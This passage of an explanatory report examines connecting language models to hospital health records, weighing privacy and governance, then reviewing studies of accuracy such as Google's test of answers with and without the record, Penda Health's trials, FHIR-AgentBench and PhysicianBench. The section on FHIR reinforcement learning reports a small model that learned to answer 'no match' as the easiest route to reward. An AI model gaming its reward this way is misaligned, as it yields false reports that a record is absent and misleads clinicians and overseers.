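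Preiksaitis and colleagues raised a related objection to using ChatGPT for medical documentation, writing that the technology "may threaten ground truth". Mayo Clinic Platform quotes them in *Is It Time to Incorporate Large Language Models into EHRs?* and replies that most clinicians do not write carefully reasoned notes anyway, and that early experiments aim only to produce a skeleton for a person to edit. This is a reasonable defense of AI-drafted notes, but it also implies that many existing notes are weak evidence.

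Wael Salloum, a cofounder of the clinical AI company Mendel, told MDedge about summaries that wrongly listed patients as having no known drug allergies. He said that if physicians constantly have to verify the system's output, that "defeats the purpose". The MDedge article dates from the time of GPT-4o, and current models make fewer such mistakes. But doctors still save little time if they check every statement, and checking only a few means trusting both the model and the chart.

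The usual remedy is to choose tasks whose answers can be checked. In a Stanford Medicine article, Shah compared this to training an intern by teaching one specific task, checking the work and then allowing "minimal supervision". ChatEHR's automations, which run fixed instructions on many charts, follow the same pattern. One that looks for infections after surgery deliberately flags too many patients, and a trained reviewer decides which ones had an infection.

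Shah and colleagues say that such automations work when the instructions rarely change, the data they use are fixed, and the team can compare the results with a "truth-set" of expert-approved answers. Stanford reruns the test whenever the underlying model changes. It cannot test the open chat window this way, because nobody knows in advance what clinicians will ask. Shah and colleagues accept that no set of benchmarks can anticipate every use.

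A truth-set, an answer key written by experts, protects better against a model misreading a chart than against errors in the chart itself. If the experts work from the same charts as the model, an error in a chart can end up in the key. People who distrust the content of records therefore need a further check, such as asking the patient or repeating a test.

### Settle access first

Staff can often correct a wrong dose before the next one is due, but nobody can make a psychiatric history private again once a stranger has copied it. A hospital that waits a year to connect its charts loses a year of benefit, and the delay may harm some patients, but it can still connect the charts later.

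A wide connection also exposes more of the record than most questions need. The cefepime question depended on four facts, but a tool that loads several years of notes to answer it may also give the model an account of the patient's depression or of violence at home. Supporters of connection reply that nobody knows beforehand which old note will matter, as with the outside diagnosis that ChatEHR found for Stanford's pathologists.

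Patients gave their doctors the information in their records to get care, often before hospitals had language models. *The Promises and Challenges of Generative AI*, a post from the American College of Healthcare Executives (ACHE), asks whether consent forms will have to change and tells hospital leaders to consider what data they share with AI platforms and how those platforms use it. Shah and colleagues warn that using AI may conflict with patients' expectation that a person will verify the results. They recommend specific notices when AI influences decisions about care, but a notice alone does not let patients refuse.

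Security chiefs worry about how much new access the models need. Esmond Kane, then chief information security officer of the hospital company Steward Health Care, told Becker's Hospital Review that this access "raises significant privacy concerns" and that health care's old technology was poorly prepared for AI. In *AI is on both sides of the firewall*, Lewis (2026) warned on December 3 that AI exposes hospitals to data risks and intrusions, and stressed the need for strict authorization. Epic reportedly paused most of its technology development in September to focus on cybersecurity, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

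Rules for AI have also lagged behind its adoption. UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh health system, and the firm KLAS Research surveyed more than two dozen health system leaders and found that many organizations were still building their governance frameworks. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Robert Eardley, CIO of University Hospitals in Cleveland, wants to match the amount of review to the risk. He said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* that his organization would sort proposed AI uses into tiers so that low-risk ones could go ahead quickly.

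#### Running the model inside the hospital

Saint-Luc keeps the model on its own premises. Its assistant finds the patient's data and writes the answer within the hospital's network, and no patient data leave it. Even a literature search could reveal something about a patient if the model put details of the case into its search terms, so Saint-Luc makes a local copy of selected material from outside sources that pose this risk and searches that instead.

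Griot and colleagues also want control over the software. They say vendors' services do not allow the customization and validation a hospital needs to make these tools useful and safe. Their server handles about two requests a second under load, far more than they expect routine clinical use to require.

A hospital that hosts a model locally can choose only from models whose developers let others download them, which excludes those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The hospital's own security team also has to protect the system. Local hosting does not stop an employee from misusing a valid login, or stop an intruder who is already inside the network.

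OpenAI offers contracts and technical controls instead. AJMC (2026) reports that hospitals using ChatGPT for Healthcare keep control of their patient data and can choose where it is stored, audit its use and manage their own encryption keys. OpenAI says it does not train its models on the content. This policy addresses Ambrozie's 2023 fear that a chatbot that learns from users' questions could help someone identify anonymous patients. Hospitals still have to rely on an outside company to keep its promises and defend its systems.

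### How information chiefs received the ChatGPT connection

Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, a launch partner, was among the first hospitals to adopt ChatGPT for Healthcare. In January 2026, before the product could connect to Epic, the hospital's CIO, Craig Kwiatkowski, wrote in a post quoted in OncoDaily's *Peter L. Slavin* that the hospital was using AI to reduce administrative work, support clinical reasoning and allow more time with patients. He was more guarded about the connection to patient records. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that he and four other health system leaders attached the same condition to it.

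Joey Meneses, another health care CIO, focused on OpenAI's strategy. He said that OpenAI now "touches both sides of the encounter", because patients can also connect their own records to ChatGPT (Smith, 2026, *AI in Healthcare*). Meneses thinks that read-only access, which he called a "stepping stone, not a destination", lets OpenAI build up clinical use without yet taking on liability for changes to the legal medical record.

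If Meneses is right, ChatGPT's inability to place orders is only temporarily reassuring. Oracle Health's agent can already create orders for tests and prescriptions during a visit, according to Awesome Capital, and Epic's AI Charting suggests orders as it listens.

For now, OpenAI does not offer the Epic connection to individual accounts, so a doctor cannot set it up without her hospital. OpenAI leaves clinicians responsible for reviewing the underlying record and making decisions about care.

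### Combining the views

A hospital can act on all three views at once. Stanford gives its model the whole record and limits its automations to tasks it has tested. It also sends every request through a self-hosted gateway that controls access and logs activity, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). Stanford plans to bring other companies' AI tools onto the same platform so that identifiable patient data "never leaves the enterprise". Saint-Luc combines a connected record with a local model.

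Shah's position has changed with the evidence. After a 2023 evaluation of seven language models on questions about health records, he told MDedge that the error rate seemed too high for routine use. Two years later, Stanford was routinely using his team's tool, ChatEHR. In January 2026, he told Trang that nobody knew whether ChatEHR's measured error rates were good or bad.

The conflict between measuring accuracy and protecting privacy is harder to resolve through design. To find out how often a tool is wrong, a hospital has to keep and study the questions and answers. Stanford's researchers analyze anonymized logs of ChatEHR conversations for this purpose, but the original logs are another collection of patient information to protect.

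Money limits the choices as well. Three full-time employees built ChatEHR's prototype in about four months, but they worked within a 900-person IT department and had help from clinicians and students. Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at Sutter Health in California, told Trang that building such a search tool takes significant engineering and continuous maintenance. Shah says Stanford will help other hospitals build their own if they have the staff. A small hospital without that staff may have to use a vendor's connection or go without one.

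### Five questions of fact

Evidence cannot settle everything here. Two people who agree on every risk may still disagree about whether a hospital needs a patient's consent before a model reads her chart. But much of the dispute depends on five questions that studies can help to answer:

1. Does patient data make the answer better? Supporters of connection assume that a model which receives the creatinine will adjust the dose. Irrelevant text might distract it instead, or the clinician might already have typed in the facts that mattered.
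2. How often do models misread a correct record? If misreadings are rare, the case for confining models to narrow tasks depends mainly on faults in the chart.
3. What happens when the record is wrong, old or incomplete? A model might notice that a patient with a penicillin allergy label has taken related drugs safely, or it might simply repeat the label. Connection is much more attractive if models can detect such conflicts.
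4. Do clinicians catch the errors? OpenAI and Stanford both rely on clinicians to verify what the model produces. If busy doctors tend to accept a fluent answer with links to the chart, that safeguard is weaker than it sounds.
5. Can hospitals protect the data once a model can read it? The answer depends on whether permissions, contracts and local hosting hold up against mistakes and deliberate attacks, and on how much more a connected model exposes than the record system already did.

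## Whether patient data makes the answer better

The cleanest way to test whether a patient's chart improves a model's answers would be to ask the same model the same question with and without the chart. Clinicians who know the chart, but not which answers used it, would then grade the results. A good study would also test the model with only the facts that a busy clinician would have typed in anyway.

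### The same question with and without the record

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, comes close to this design. It paired 2,257 health questions with 1,945 real, de-identified US patient records. Some questions were web searches, some followed common patterns of chatbot use, and others came from nurses' notes of patients' phone calls. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, answered each question once with no record, once with a basic summary of the patient's demographics, conditions and medications (about 270 words), and once with the full clinical notes (about 13,000 words on average).

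Automated raters graded every answer, and clinicians graded the answers to 95 of the questions. All of them could see the patient's full record, however much of it the model had received. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a higher score was better on every measure. The clinicians' averages were:

| Measure | No record | Basic summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
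| Clear next steps | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Freedom from harm | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with medical consensus | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

If the five points of the helpfulness scale are evenly spaced, adding the record raised the average answer from roughly "moderately helpful" to "very helpful". The gains in the first two rows are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in the last two could be. Clinicians did rate harm as significantly less likely with the full notes than with no record, though their other harm ratings did not clearly differ. Agreement with medical consensus had little room to rise, since whether a general explanation is correct doesn't depend on who asks for it.

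One question was about the clinical significance of tachycardia, a fast heart rate. The matching record belonged to a 16-year-old girl who was losing weight and always tired. Without the record, Gemini defined the term and listed possible causes. With the full notes, it described her fast pulse as persistent, linked it to the weight loss and fatigue, and explained the thyroid and blood tests her doctor had ordered. A clinician rated the first answer "slightly helpful" and the second "extremely helpful".

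On the same 95 questions, the automated raters gave answers based on the full notes 0.95 for helpfulness, about twice the clinicians' score. The automated scores also showed significant gains in safety and accuracy across all 2,257 questions. Clinicians have not yet confirmed those gains on a larger sample, so the evidence that the record makes answers safer is much weaker than the evidence that it makes them more helpful.

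Even the result on helpfulness needs some caution. Gemini was told to answer directly, explain its reasoning and consider other diagnoses when it had a record, but received only the bare question when it had none. The instructions may account for part of the gain, although Sayres and colleagues tried other, more detailed instructions and saw only modest improvements over using none. Blinding is also difficult, because a clinician who reads an answer that mentions the patient's visit in March can tell that the model had her record. The researchers kept only questions that a person with that record might plausibly ask, so the results do not apply to questions unrelated to the record.

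The full notes contained nearly 50 times as much text as the summary, but clinicians did not find the answers based on them any more helpful. On the 22 web searches they graded, answers scored 0.23 with the full notes and 0.48 with the summary, though a gap that size could be chance in so small a group. People who want to limit access could reasonably argue for a short summary as the default, although someone has to produce it, and in this study the researchers generated it from the full notes. The summary also left gaps that the model sometimes filled by inventing facts. For a question about mammogram results, Gemini recognized that they were missing when it had the full notes, but made some up when it had only the summary.

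Answering clinicians' questions may also require more of the chart than answering patients' questions. If a man asks whether snoring is unhealthy, his diagnosis and medication lists probably contain most of the relevant information, especially if they mention his sleep apnea. Stanford's pathologists, however, needed an old diagnosis from another institution.

### Choosing drugs and doses

Sayres and colleagues describe their study as, to their knowledge, the first rigorous assessment of what a record adds to answers to people's health questions. Studies that isolate the record's effect on drug choice, kidney dosing, allergies or interactions seem to be even rarer, although those decisions are much of the reason for connecting models to records. In *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations*, Medeiros Neto, Barros and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies of treatment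 advice from language models. Their nine research questions covered subjects such as diseases, models, prompts and evaluation methods, but not whether the advice improved when the model had the patient's data.

Researchers more often give every model the patient's details and grade how it uses them. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from the hospital records of 584 patients. Each question gives the patient's allergies, medical history and home medications, then a timeline of test results, scans, procedures and earlier prescriptions. The model must pick the drugs that doctors ordered next, with the right dose and route, from a list that includes five wrong options.

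The wrong options have to be drugs that only this patient's details rule out. For a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate is a suitable wrong option, but nitrofurantoin isn't, because it doesn't treat pneumonia in anyone. Older tests were much cruder because they ignored doses and put heparin and enoxaparin under the same code, although only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment.

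Because of this design, a model without the record could do little more than guess, so RxEval cannot show how much patient data helps in ordinary use. It does show that having the data does not guarantee a correct answer. The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked exactly the right set of prescriptions for 46.1% of the questions. One missing drug makes an answer wrong by this standard, and the model scored 77.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit. The answer key also reflects what the doctors ordered, which may not always have been the best treatment. But Chen and colleagues found that even leading models overlooked facts stated in the patient's details, or had the right facts and failed to draw the clinical conclusion. Performance fell late in hospital stays, when the timeline was longer.

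Another limit is that data on a patient's kidney function improves the dose only if the model can also recall or look up the right dosing rule. In the case series *User Beware*, six investigators asked the free versions of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for doses of the antibiotics cefepime and meropenem. They used three standard cases: an adult with acute kidney injury and two children on continuous kidney replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis. The paper's subtitle reports "inaccuracy and inconsistency" in the chatbots' recommendations. The cases were difficult, and even specialists have little evidence to guide dosing in them. The free chatbots of mid-2025 were also much weaker than today's models.

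In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), a study from everyday clinical work, clinicians rated draft replies to patients from Epic's built-in tool and from models that the institution managed itself. The institution's models received relevant information from several record systems, including radiation oncology data, and their drafts scored relatively well for completeness and overall quality. The researchers suggest that this retrieval may explain the ratings, but the result is hard to interpret because the two systems also used different prompts, and the institution's prompts placed fewer limits on the reply.

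### OpenAI's physician ratings

OpenAI published a larger evaluation when it connected ChatGPT to Epic. Physicians rated answers based on connected records in 27 kinds of clinical work, such as pre-visit reviews, medication reviews and handoff summaries. Of 4,363 ratings, 99.1% were "safe" and about 39 were not.

*New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the lowest figure for medication history and safety review, where physicians rated 97.9% of 284 answers safe, or all but about six. The article describes the 99.1% as an average. If OpenAI averaged the 27 percentages without weighting them by number of ratings, the true total could be somewhat above or below 39.

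Six unsafe answers are too few to support firm conclusions about medication reviews. If the ratings were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%. Medication review may not be riskier than the other uses. If all 27 uses had the same 0.9% risk, two or three unsafe answers would be typical in 284, and it would not be surprising if one use reached six by chance. Still, a hospital group that ran 1,000 medication reviews a day would receive about 21 unsafe answers daily at the measured rate.

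OpenAI's announcement includes no comparison group, so the ratings don't measure what the record contributed. Suppose physicians had also rated ChatGPT's answers to the same questions without the record. If 90% of those answers had been safe, adding the record would have prevented about nine in ten unsafe answers. If 99.1% had been safe, adding it would have made no difference to safety, and if 99.9% had been safe, it would have made unsafe answers more common.

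A model can score well without a patient's record. In Google's study, clinicians sometimes commented that the answers without a record were general and unlikely to cause harm. Advice to check a patient's allergies before prescribing is safe, but it doesn't help a doctor who wanted to know what the allergies were. OpenAI also does not compare ChatGPT with a junior doctor doing the same medication review, who would sometimes make unsafe mistakes too.

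In the announcement, OpenAI does not define "safe" or explain whether the physicians checked each answer against the whole chart, which they would have to do to notice an omission. It gives separate accuracy figures only for questions about public sources, not for answers based on patients' charts. For example, physicians rated the accuracy of 98.6% of the answers based on DailyMed's drug labels as "good" or better.

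### A decision-support tool in Kenyan clinics

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, did include comparison groups. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, is part of the clinics' record system. Whenever a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, it sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

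Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025, after Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were coauthors. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

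The physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so part of the improvement may be better documentation of the same care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in taking the patient's history, which could reflect either fuller notes or better questions to the patient. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Korom and colleagues also had language models review the visits, and the models found larger reductions in errors than the physicians did, much as Google's automated raters had rated connected answers more favorably.

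A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 AI patients but only 24 controls. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helped patients recover, though it could not rule out a modest benefit.

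As in the first study, the notes looked better. Experts reviewing 2,000 visits more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. They found no clear difference in how often feverish patients received antibiotics correctly. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Better notes may eventually lead to better health, but Agweyu and colleagues mention an estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

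Both studies compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, and all of them used the same record system. The results support building a model into that system, but they don't show how much the patient's past data added. AI Consult worked from what the clinician had entered during the visit, not from years of earlier notes. Only 1.5% of the patients in the trial were over 55, and most had infections or fevers, so many probably had little medical history for a model to use. A hospital with many older patients who have several diseases might gain more from a connected record, or have more problems with it. To measure the value of the connection, a trial would need another group of clinicians who used the same model without a link to the record.

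### Reading an X-ray beside the chart

A patient's chart can give a vision-language model facts that no picture contains, such as when a central line was put in and whether the patient has had a fever since. A bedside photograph of reddened skin around the line is more informative if yesterday's nursing note described the skin as normal. EHRXQA, an early benchmark from 2023, combined questions about chest X-rays with questions about hospital database tables. Newer benchmarks test whether models actually use both the image and the record.

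Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, had models decide whether a chest X-ray was normal or showed one of five problems, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. They gave the models the image, the clinical text that went with it, or both. They then created conflicts by replacing the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite result, and scored the answers against the original patient's diagnosis. The share of correct answers was:

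| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both, with the text replaced | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Both, with the image replaced | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Adding text to the image raised GPT-5's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but GPT-5 did just as well with the text alone, so the gain is weaker evidence for connecting image models to the record than it first appears. A model that read only the text would be right 83% of the time with the correct text and about 17% of the time with text from a patient with the opposite result. GPT-5 scored 18% with the mismatched text, almost exactly what it would have scored by ignoring the X-ray. Some models did worse with both text and image than with text alone. The accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model, fell from 81% to 76% when it was also given the image.

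The test may exaggerate this weakness. Its diagnoses follow a labeling scheme that extracts findings from written radiology reports, which gives text an advantage over the image. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also have successors, which may read images better. Even so, hospitals would most want help with an X-ray before a radiologist has reported on it, when the available text is older reports and notes. A model that follows the text would then tend to repeat the old findings and miss what has changed.

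None of the five problems involved a line or tube, and the test included no bedside photographs. Deciding whether a catheter tip is in the right place depends more on the image, because the text may record only that someone inserted the line. Restrepo and colleagues' results are a reason to test models on such tasks with the image removed or replaced, since a good score on the complete case can come entirely from the text.

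### When extra detail makes the answer worse

Much of a patient's chart is irrelevant to any given question, and early experiments suggested that irrelevant details could seriously mislead a model. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) added plausible but irrelevant details to descriptions of patients. Gemini changed its diagnosis in 40% of the altered cases and ChatGPT in 30%. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) introduced MedDistractQA, a test that inserts distracting statements into medical exam questions. The paper raised the concern that software that turns conversations during visits into notes would fill charts with more irrelevant material. It also cited earlier work in which changing the order of the clinical details reduced diagnostic accuracy by up to 18%.

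The best models have since become much better at ignoring clearly irrelevant material. In a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain scan, to each chest X-ray case. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Accuracy fell more in weaker models, dropping from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5, an older open model. Hospitals that run a smaller model on their own hardware to protect privacy may therefore need to select the data more carefully. Five short reports are also a much easier test than a real chart.

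Details that seem relevant but point to the wrong diagnosis are harder to ignore. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested models on 318 diagnostic cases, revealed one piece at a time, after inserting weak or strong evidence for a preselected wrong diagnosis. Strong misleading evidence made the models more confident in the wrong diagnosis and lowered their final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. Inserting the evidence later in the case still shifted the models toward the wrong diagnosis.

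The same researchers tested two kinds of added text that contained no new diagnostic information. One repeated evidence the model already had, and the other was clinically irrelevant. The model's next diagnosis differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although the choice of version should not have affected it. Charts contain many copied notes, so a connected model will process the same evidence repeatedly.

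An old diagnosis can also anchor a model, causing it to settle on that disease too early without adequately considering other causes. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians saw this happen when patients named a disease in their questions. For example, when someone asked about lymphoma, the model addressed that possibility without first exploring the symptoms more broadly. Those patients supplied the diagnosis themselves, but one in the record could have the same effect.

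Sayres and colleagues found a few cases in which patient data made the answer worse. When one patient asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini's answer covered only conditions already listed in the patient's record, such as hand dermatitis and allergic reactions. A clinician flagged the answer as potentially harmful because it ignored other causes and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor. Another patient asked for instructions to follow after a skin biopsy, and Gemini based its answer on a biopsy from three years earlier. The record showed later visits, so the clinicians thought the question was probably about a newer biopsy. Gemini could not have made that mistake without the record, and general instructions for biopsy wound care would probably have served the patient better.

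## How often models misread a correct record

The three-year-old biopsy in the Gemini example was real and accurately recorded, but Gemini applied it to the wrong question. A hospital could correct every mistake in its charts and still get errors like this one. How common they are depends on how much of the chart a question involves. Good models are right about 95% of the time when they look up a single documented fact in a short chart. The best model tested in spring 2026 completed fewer than half of its tasks when asked to review a chart as a consulting specialist would, although misreading caused only some of the failures.

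### Looking up one fact

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models on the records of 183 patients from one Finnish hospital region who had been screened for, diagnosed with or treated for breast cancer. An oncologist answered up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as which breast had the tumor and the year of the first cancer diagnosis. Each model received the patient's whole record, mostly in Finnish, and answered the same questions.

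The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with the oncologist on 95.3% of 1,664 questions. A simple program that only matched words got 45.4%, so most answers took some interpretation. An oncologist reviewed the 78 Llama answers that grading software had marked wrong. Fifteen were right, 15 had errors of no clinical importance, and 48 had clinically significant errors, which is 2.9% of all answers. Nobody rechecked the answers that the software had accepted, so the true rate could be slightly higher.

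The researchers also asked every question in a second wording with the same meaning. In 16 cases, just under 1%, the model answered one wording correctly but made a clinically significant error on the other. They had turned off random variation in the model's output, so the difference came from the wording alone. A doctor who asks only once cannot know whether another wording would have produced a different answer.

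Models did best on facts that a pathology report states outright, such as the type of tumor. They had more trouble with the order of events and with numbers. Accuracy in identifying whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across the systems. For the percentage of tumor cells with progesterone receptors, it ranged from 25.0% to 95.7%.

The test was easier than clinical practice in two ways. First, the instructions listed the permitted answers to each question. Second, the oncologist labeled all the charts twice, two months apart, and the researchers kept only the questions that got the same answer both times (87.4%). This made the answer key more reliable but probably removed many of the hardest cases.

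### Counting rows in a table

Much of a hospital chart is long tables, and answering a question about them may require counting. In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on tables drawn from 50,000 emergency visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Each table had between 5 and 25 rows and as many columns. The models had to count the rows that met one condition, or filter them by several conditions, including at least one exclusion. For example, a filtering task might be to count the patients who came by ambulance but were not admitted.

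GPT-4o filtered correctly 49.4% of the time when it answered directly, 77.4% when it reasoned step by step, and nearly always when it wrote a short program that ordinary software then ran on the table. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest. Extra rows lowered accuracy much more than extra columns did, presumably because each row is another chance to miscount.

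Code did not help every model. Llama-3.3-70B reached 85.8% by reasoning but returned output in the wrong format in 98% of its coding attempts. The coding test had only 50 attempts per model, compared with 1,250 in the reasoning test.

All nine models are from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would handle a 25-row table far better. The tasks were also ones an administrator would do, counting visits by many patients. But doctors ask similar questions about one patient, such as how many times she had a fever this week. If a model reads 60 temperatures and reports four fevers, the doctor can check the total only by recounting. A short program that counts temperatures above 38°C is easier to check, and it works just as well on 6,000 rows.

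### Searching a record in FHIR format

The Finnish and Mount Sinai tests gave the model the data it needed, whereas *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) made it search for the data. The benchmark links 2,931 questions, each about one patient and written with help from hospital staff, to real, de-identified records in FHIR format. The average record had about 9,000 resources, but four out of five questions needed at most two of them.

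The best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 50.0% of the questions correctly. It could search in several steps and write code to process what it found. Without code, its accuracy fell to 20%, even though it retrieved slightly more of the resources it needed (71%, compared with 68%). Much of the difficulty was therefore in interpreting the data after finding them. FHIR resources contain nested fields and links, which the models often failed to navigate correctly.

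Newer general-purpose models improved on this only modestly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested models on 424 of the questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 52%, and GLM-5, a large open model, scored 59%. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by letting it attempt questions repeatedly and rewarding correct answers, which raised its score from 20% to 77%.

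About a quarter of the questions have no matching record, so the right answer is "none" or "no". Early in training, the small model learned to report no match because that was the easiest way to earn a reward. It got better at finding records only later. A hospital that trains its own model this way should check separately how often the model wrongly reports that something is absent. The training and test questions also came from the same set of 100 patients, so the 77% shows how much a model can gain by learning one system's conventions, and may not carry over to another hospital.

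### Combining many entries

*EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a hospital database with 31 tables covering 365,000 patients. The agents had up to 50 turns to query it, look at the results and try again. The best score in the main comparison was 62.3%. GPT-5.4 reached 65% in a separate run that the researchers used to find questions worth checking by hand.

These totals combine questions about one patient, on which GPT-5.4 averaged about 85% across six subject areas, with questions about groups of patients, on which it averaged 45%. It correctly answered 91% of single-patient questions on laboratory data, 80% of those on medications and 78% of those on vital signs. The single-patient scores are more relevant here because a clinician at the bedside mostly asks about one patient. They are also much higher than the FHIR-AgentBench scores, though the models, questions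 and data formats all differ.

Qiao and colleagues also had nine models run a fifth of the tasks four times. The strongest models were right about 62% of the time on a single run, but they got fewer than 53% of tasks right on all four runs, so roughly one in seven of their successes, at least, was partly luck. The researchers had set random variation to zero, but in practice this does not make every model fully repeatable.

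### Reviewing a chart like a specialist

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks. It adapts 100 real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the chart and writes back with advice. The agent works in a test copy of a record system, where it has to find the relevant data, interpret them, place orders and write a plan. This takes an average of 27 tool calls (requests to the record system). The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

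Liu and colleagues ran each model three times and reported three measures. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model finishes in one attempt, averaged over the three runs. Pass@3 estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, which was 57.4% for GPT-5.5. Pass^3 is the share of tasks a model finishes in all three runs.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
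| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (best open model) | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |

In a typical run, GPT-5.5 finished about 46 tasks, but it failed 18 of those in at least one other run. The 28% of tasks that it finished in every run is the more important figure for a hospital that wants to depend on such an agent.

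The scoring is strict, however, because a model must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task, a model that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks, if its failures were independent. A model that scores 46% could therefore still get most of the steps right. Scores are much higher on shorter tasks. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes an earlier test, made up mostly of single steps, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 69.67% of the time, although it is a far weaker model than GPT-5.5.

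#### One task, six checkpoints

One patient is a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it, and has written to her doctor about fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heart rate. The agent has to pass these checkpoints:

1. Retrieve the cause of her condition, her current doses, and her recent hormone results, blood pressure and heart rate.
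2. Recognize that her dose is at the low end of the normal range, and say whether her condition is primary or secondary.
3. Propose a specific new dose, with reasons.
4. Order a referral to cardiology.
5. Say what should happen if she does not improve.
6. Write a complete plan without unsafe advice.

The second checkpoint matters because the two forms need different treatment. In the primary form, the adrenal glands have failed and usually stop making both cortisol and aldosterone, a hormone that helps the body retain salt. In the secondary form, the glands lack a signal from the pituitary but still make aldosterone.

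One of Claude Opus 4.6's 44 tool calls returned a note of a phone call from less than three weeks earlier, which described the patient's condition as secondary and attributed it to steroid eye drops and opioids. Opus called the note "very informative", but its plan diagnosed the primary form, mainly because of a high result for renin, a kidney enzyme that helps to control aldosterone. The plan recommended fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone, which she did not need and which could raise her blood pressure and lower her potassium. Opus mentioned cardiology as a later step if her blood pressure stayed high, but never ordered the referral.

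On the benchmark's website, Liu and colleagues report that Opus passed two of the six checkpoints. They describe failures in retrieval, the diagnosis, the referral and the written plan, so the two it passed must be the new dose and the instructions in case the patient did not improve. A doctor skimming the plan would have seen a sensible hydrocortisone dose next to a drug she should not take.

#### Where the failures fall

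Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by what each tested. For GPT-5.5, 10% of failures were in retrieving data, 43% in clinical reasoning, 19% in carrying out actions and 28% in documentation. Across all 12 models, reasoning made up half of the failures. The benchmark may test reasoning more often than the other skills, so these shares do not prove that models are worst at it. In the adrenal task, for example, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning.

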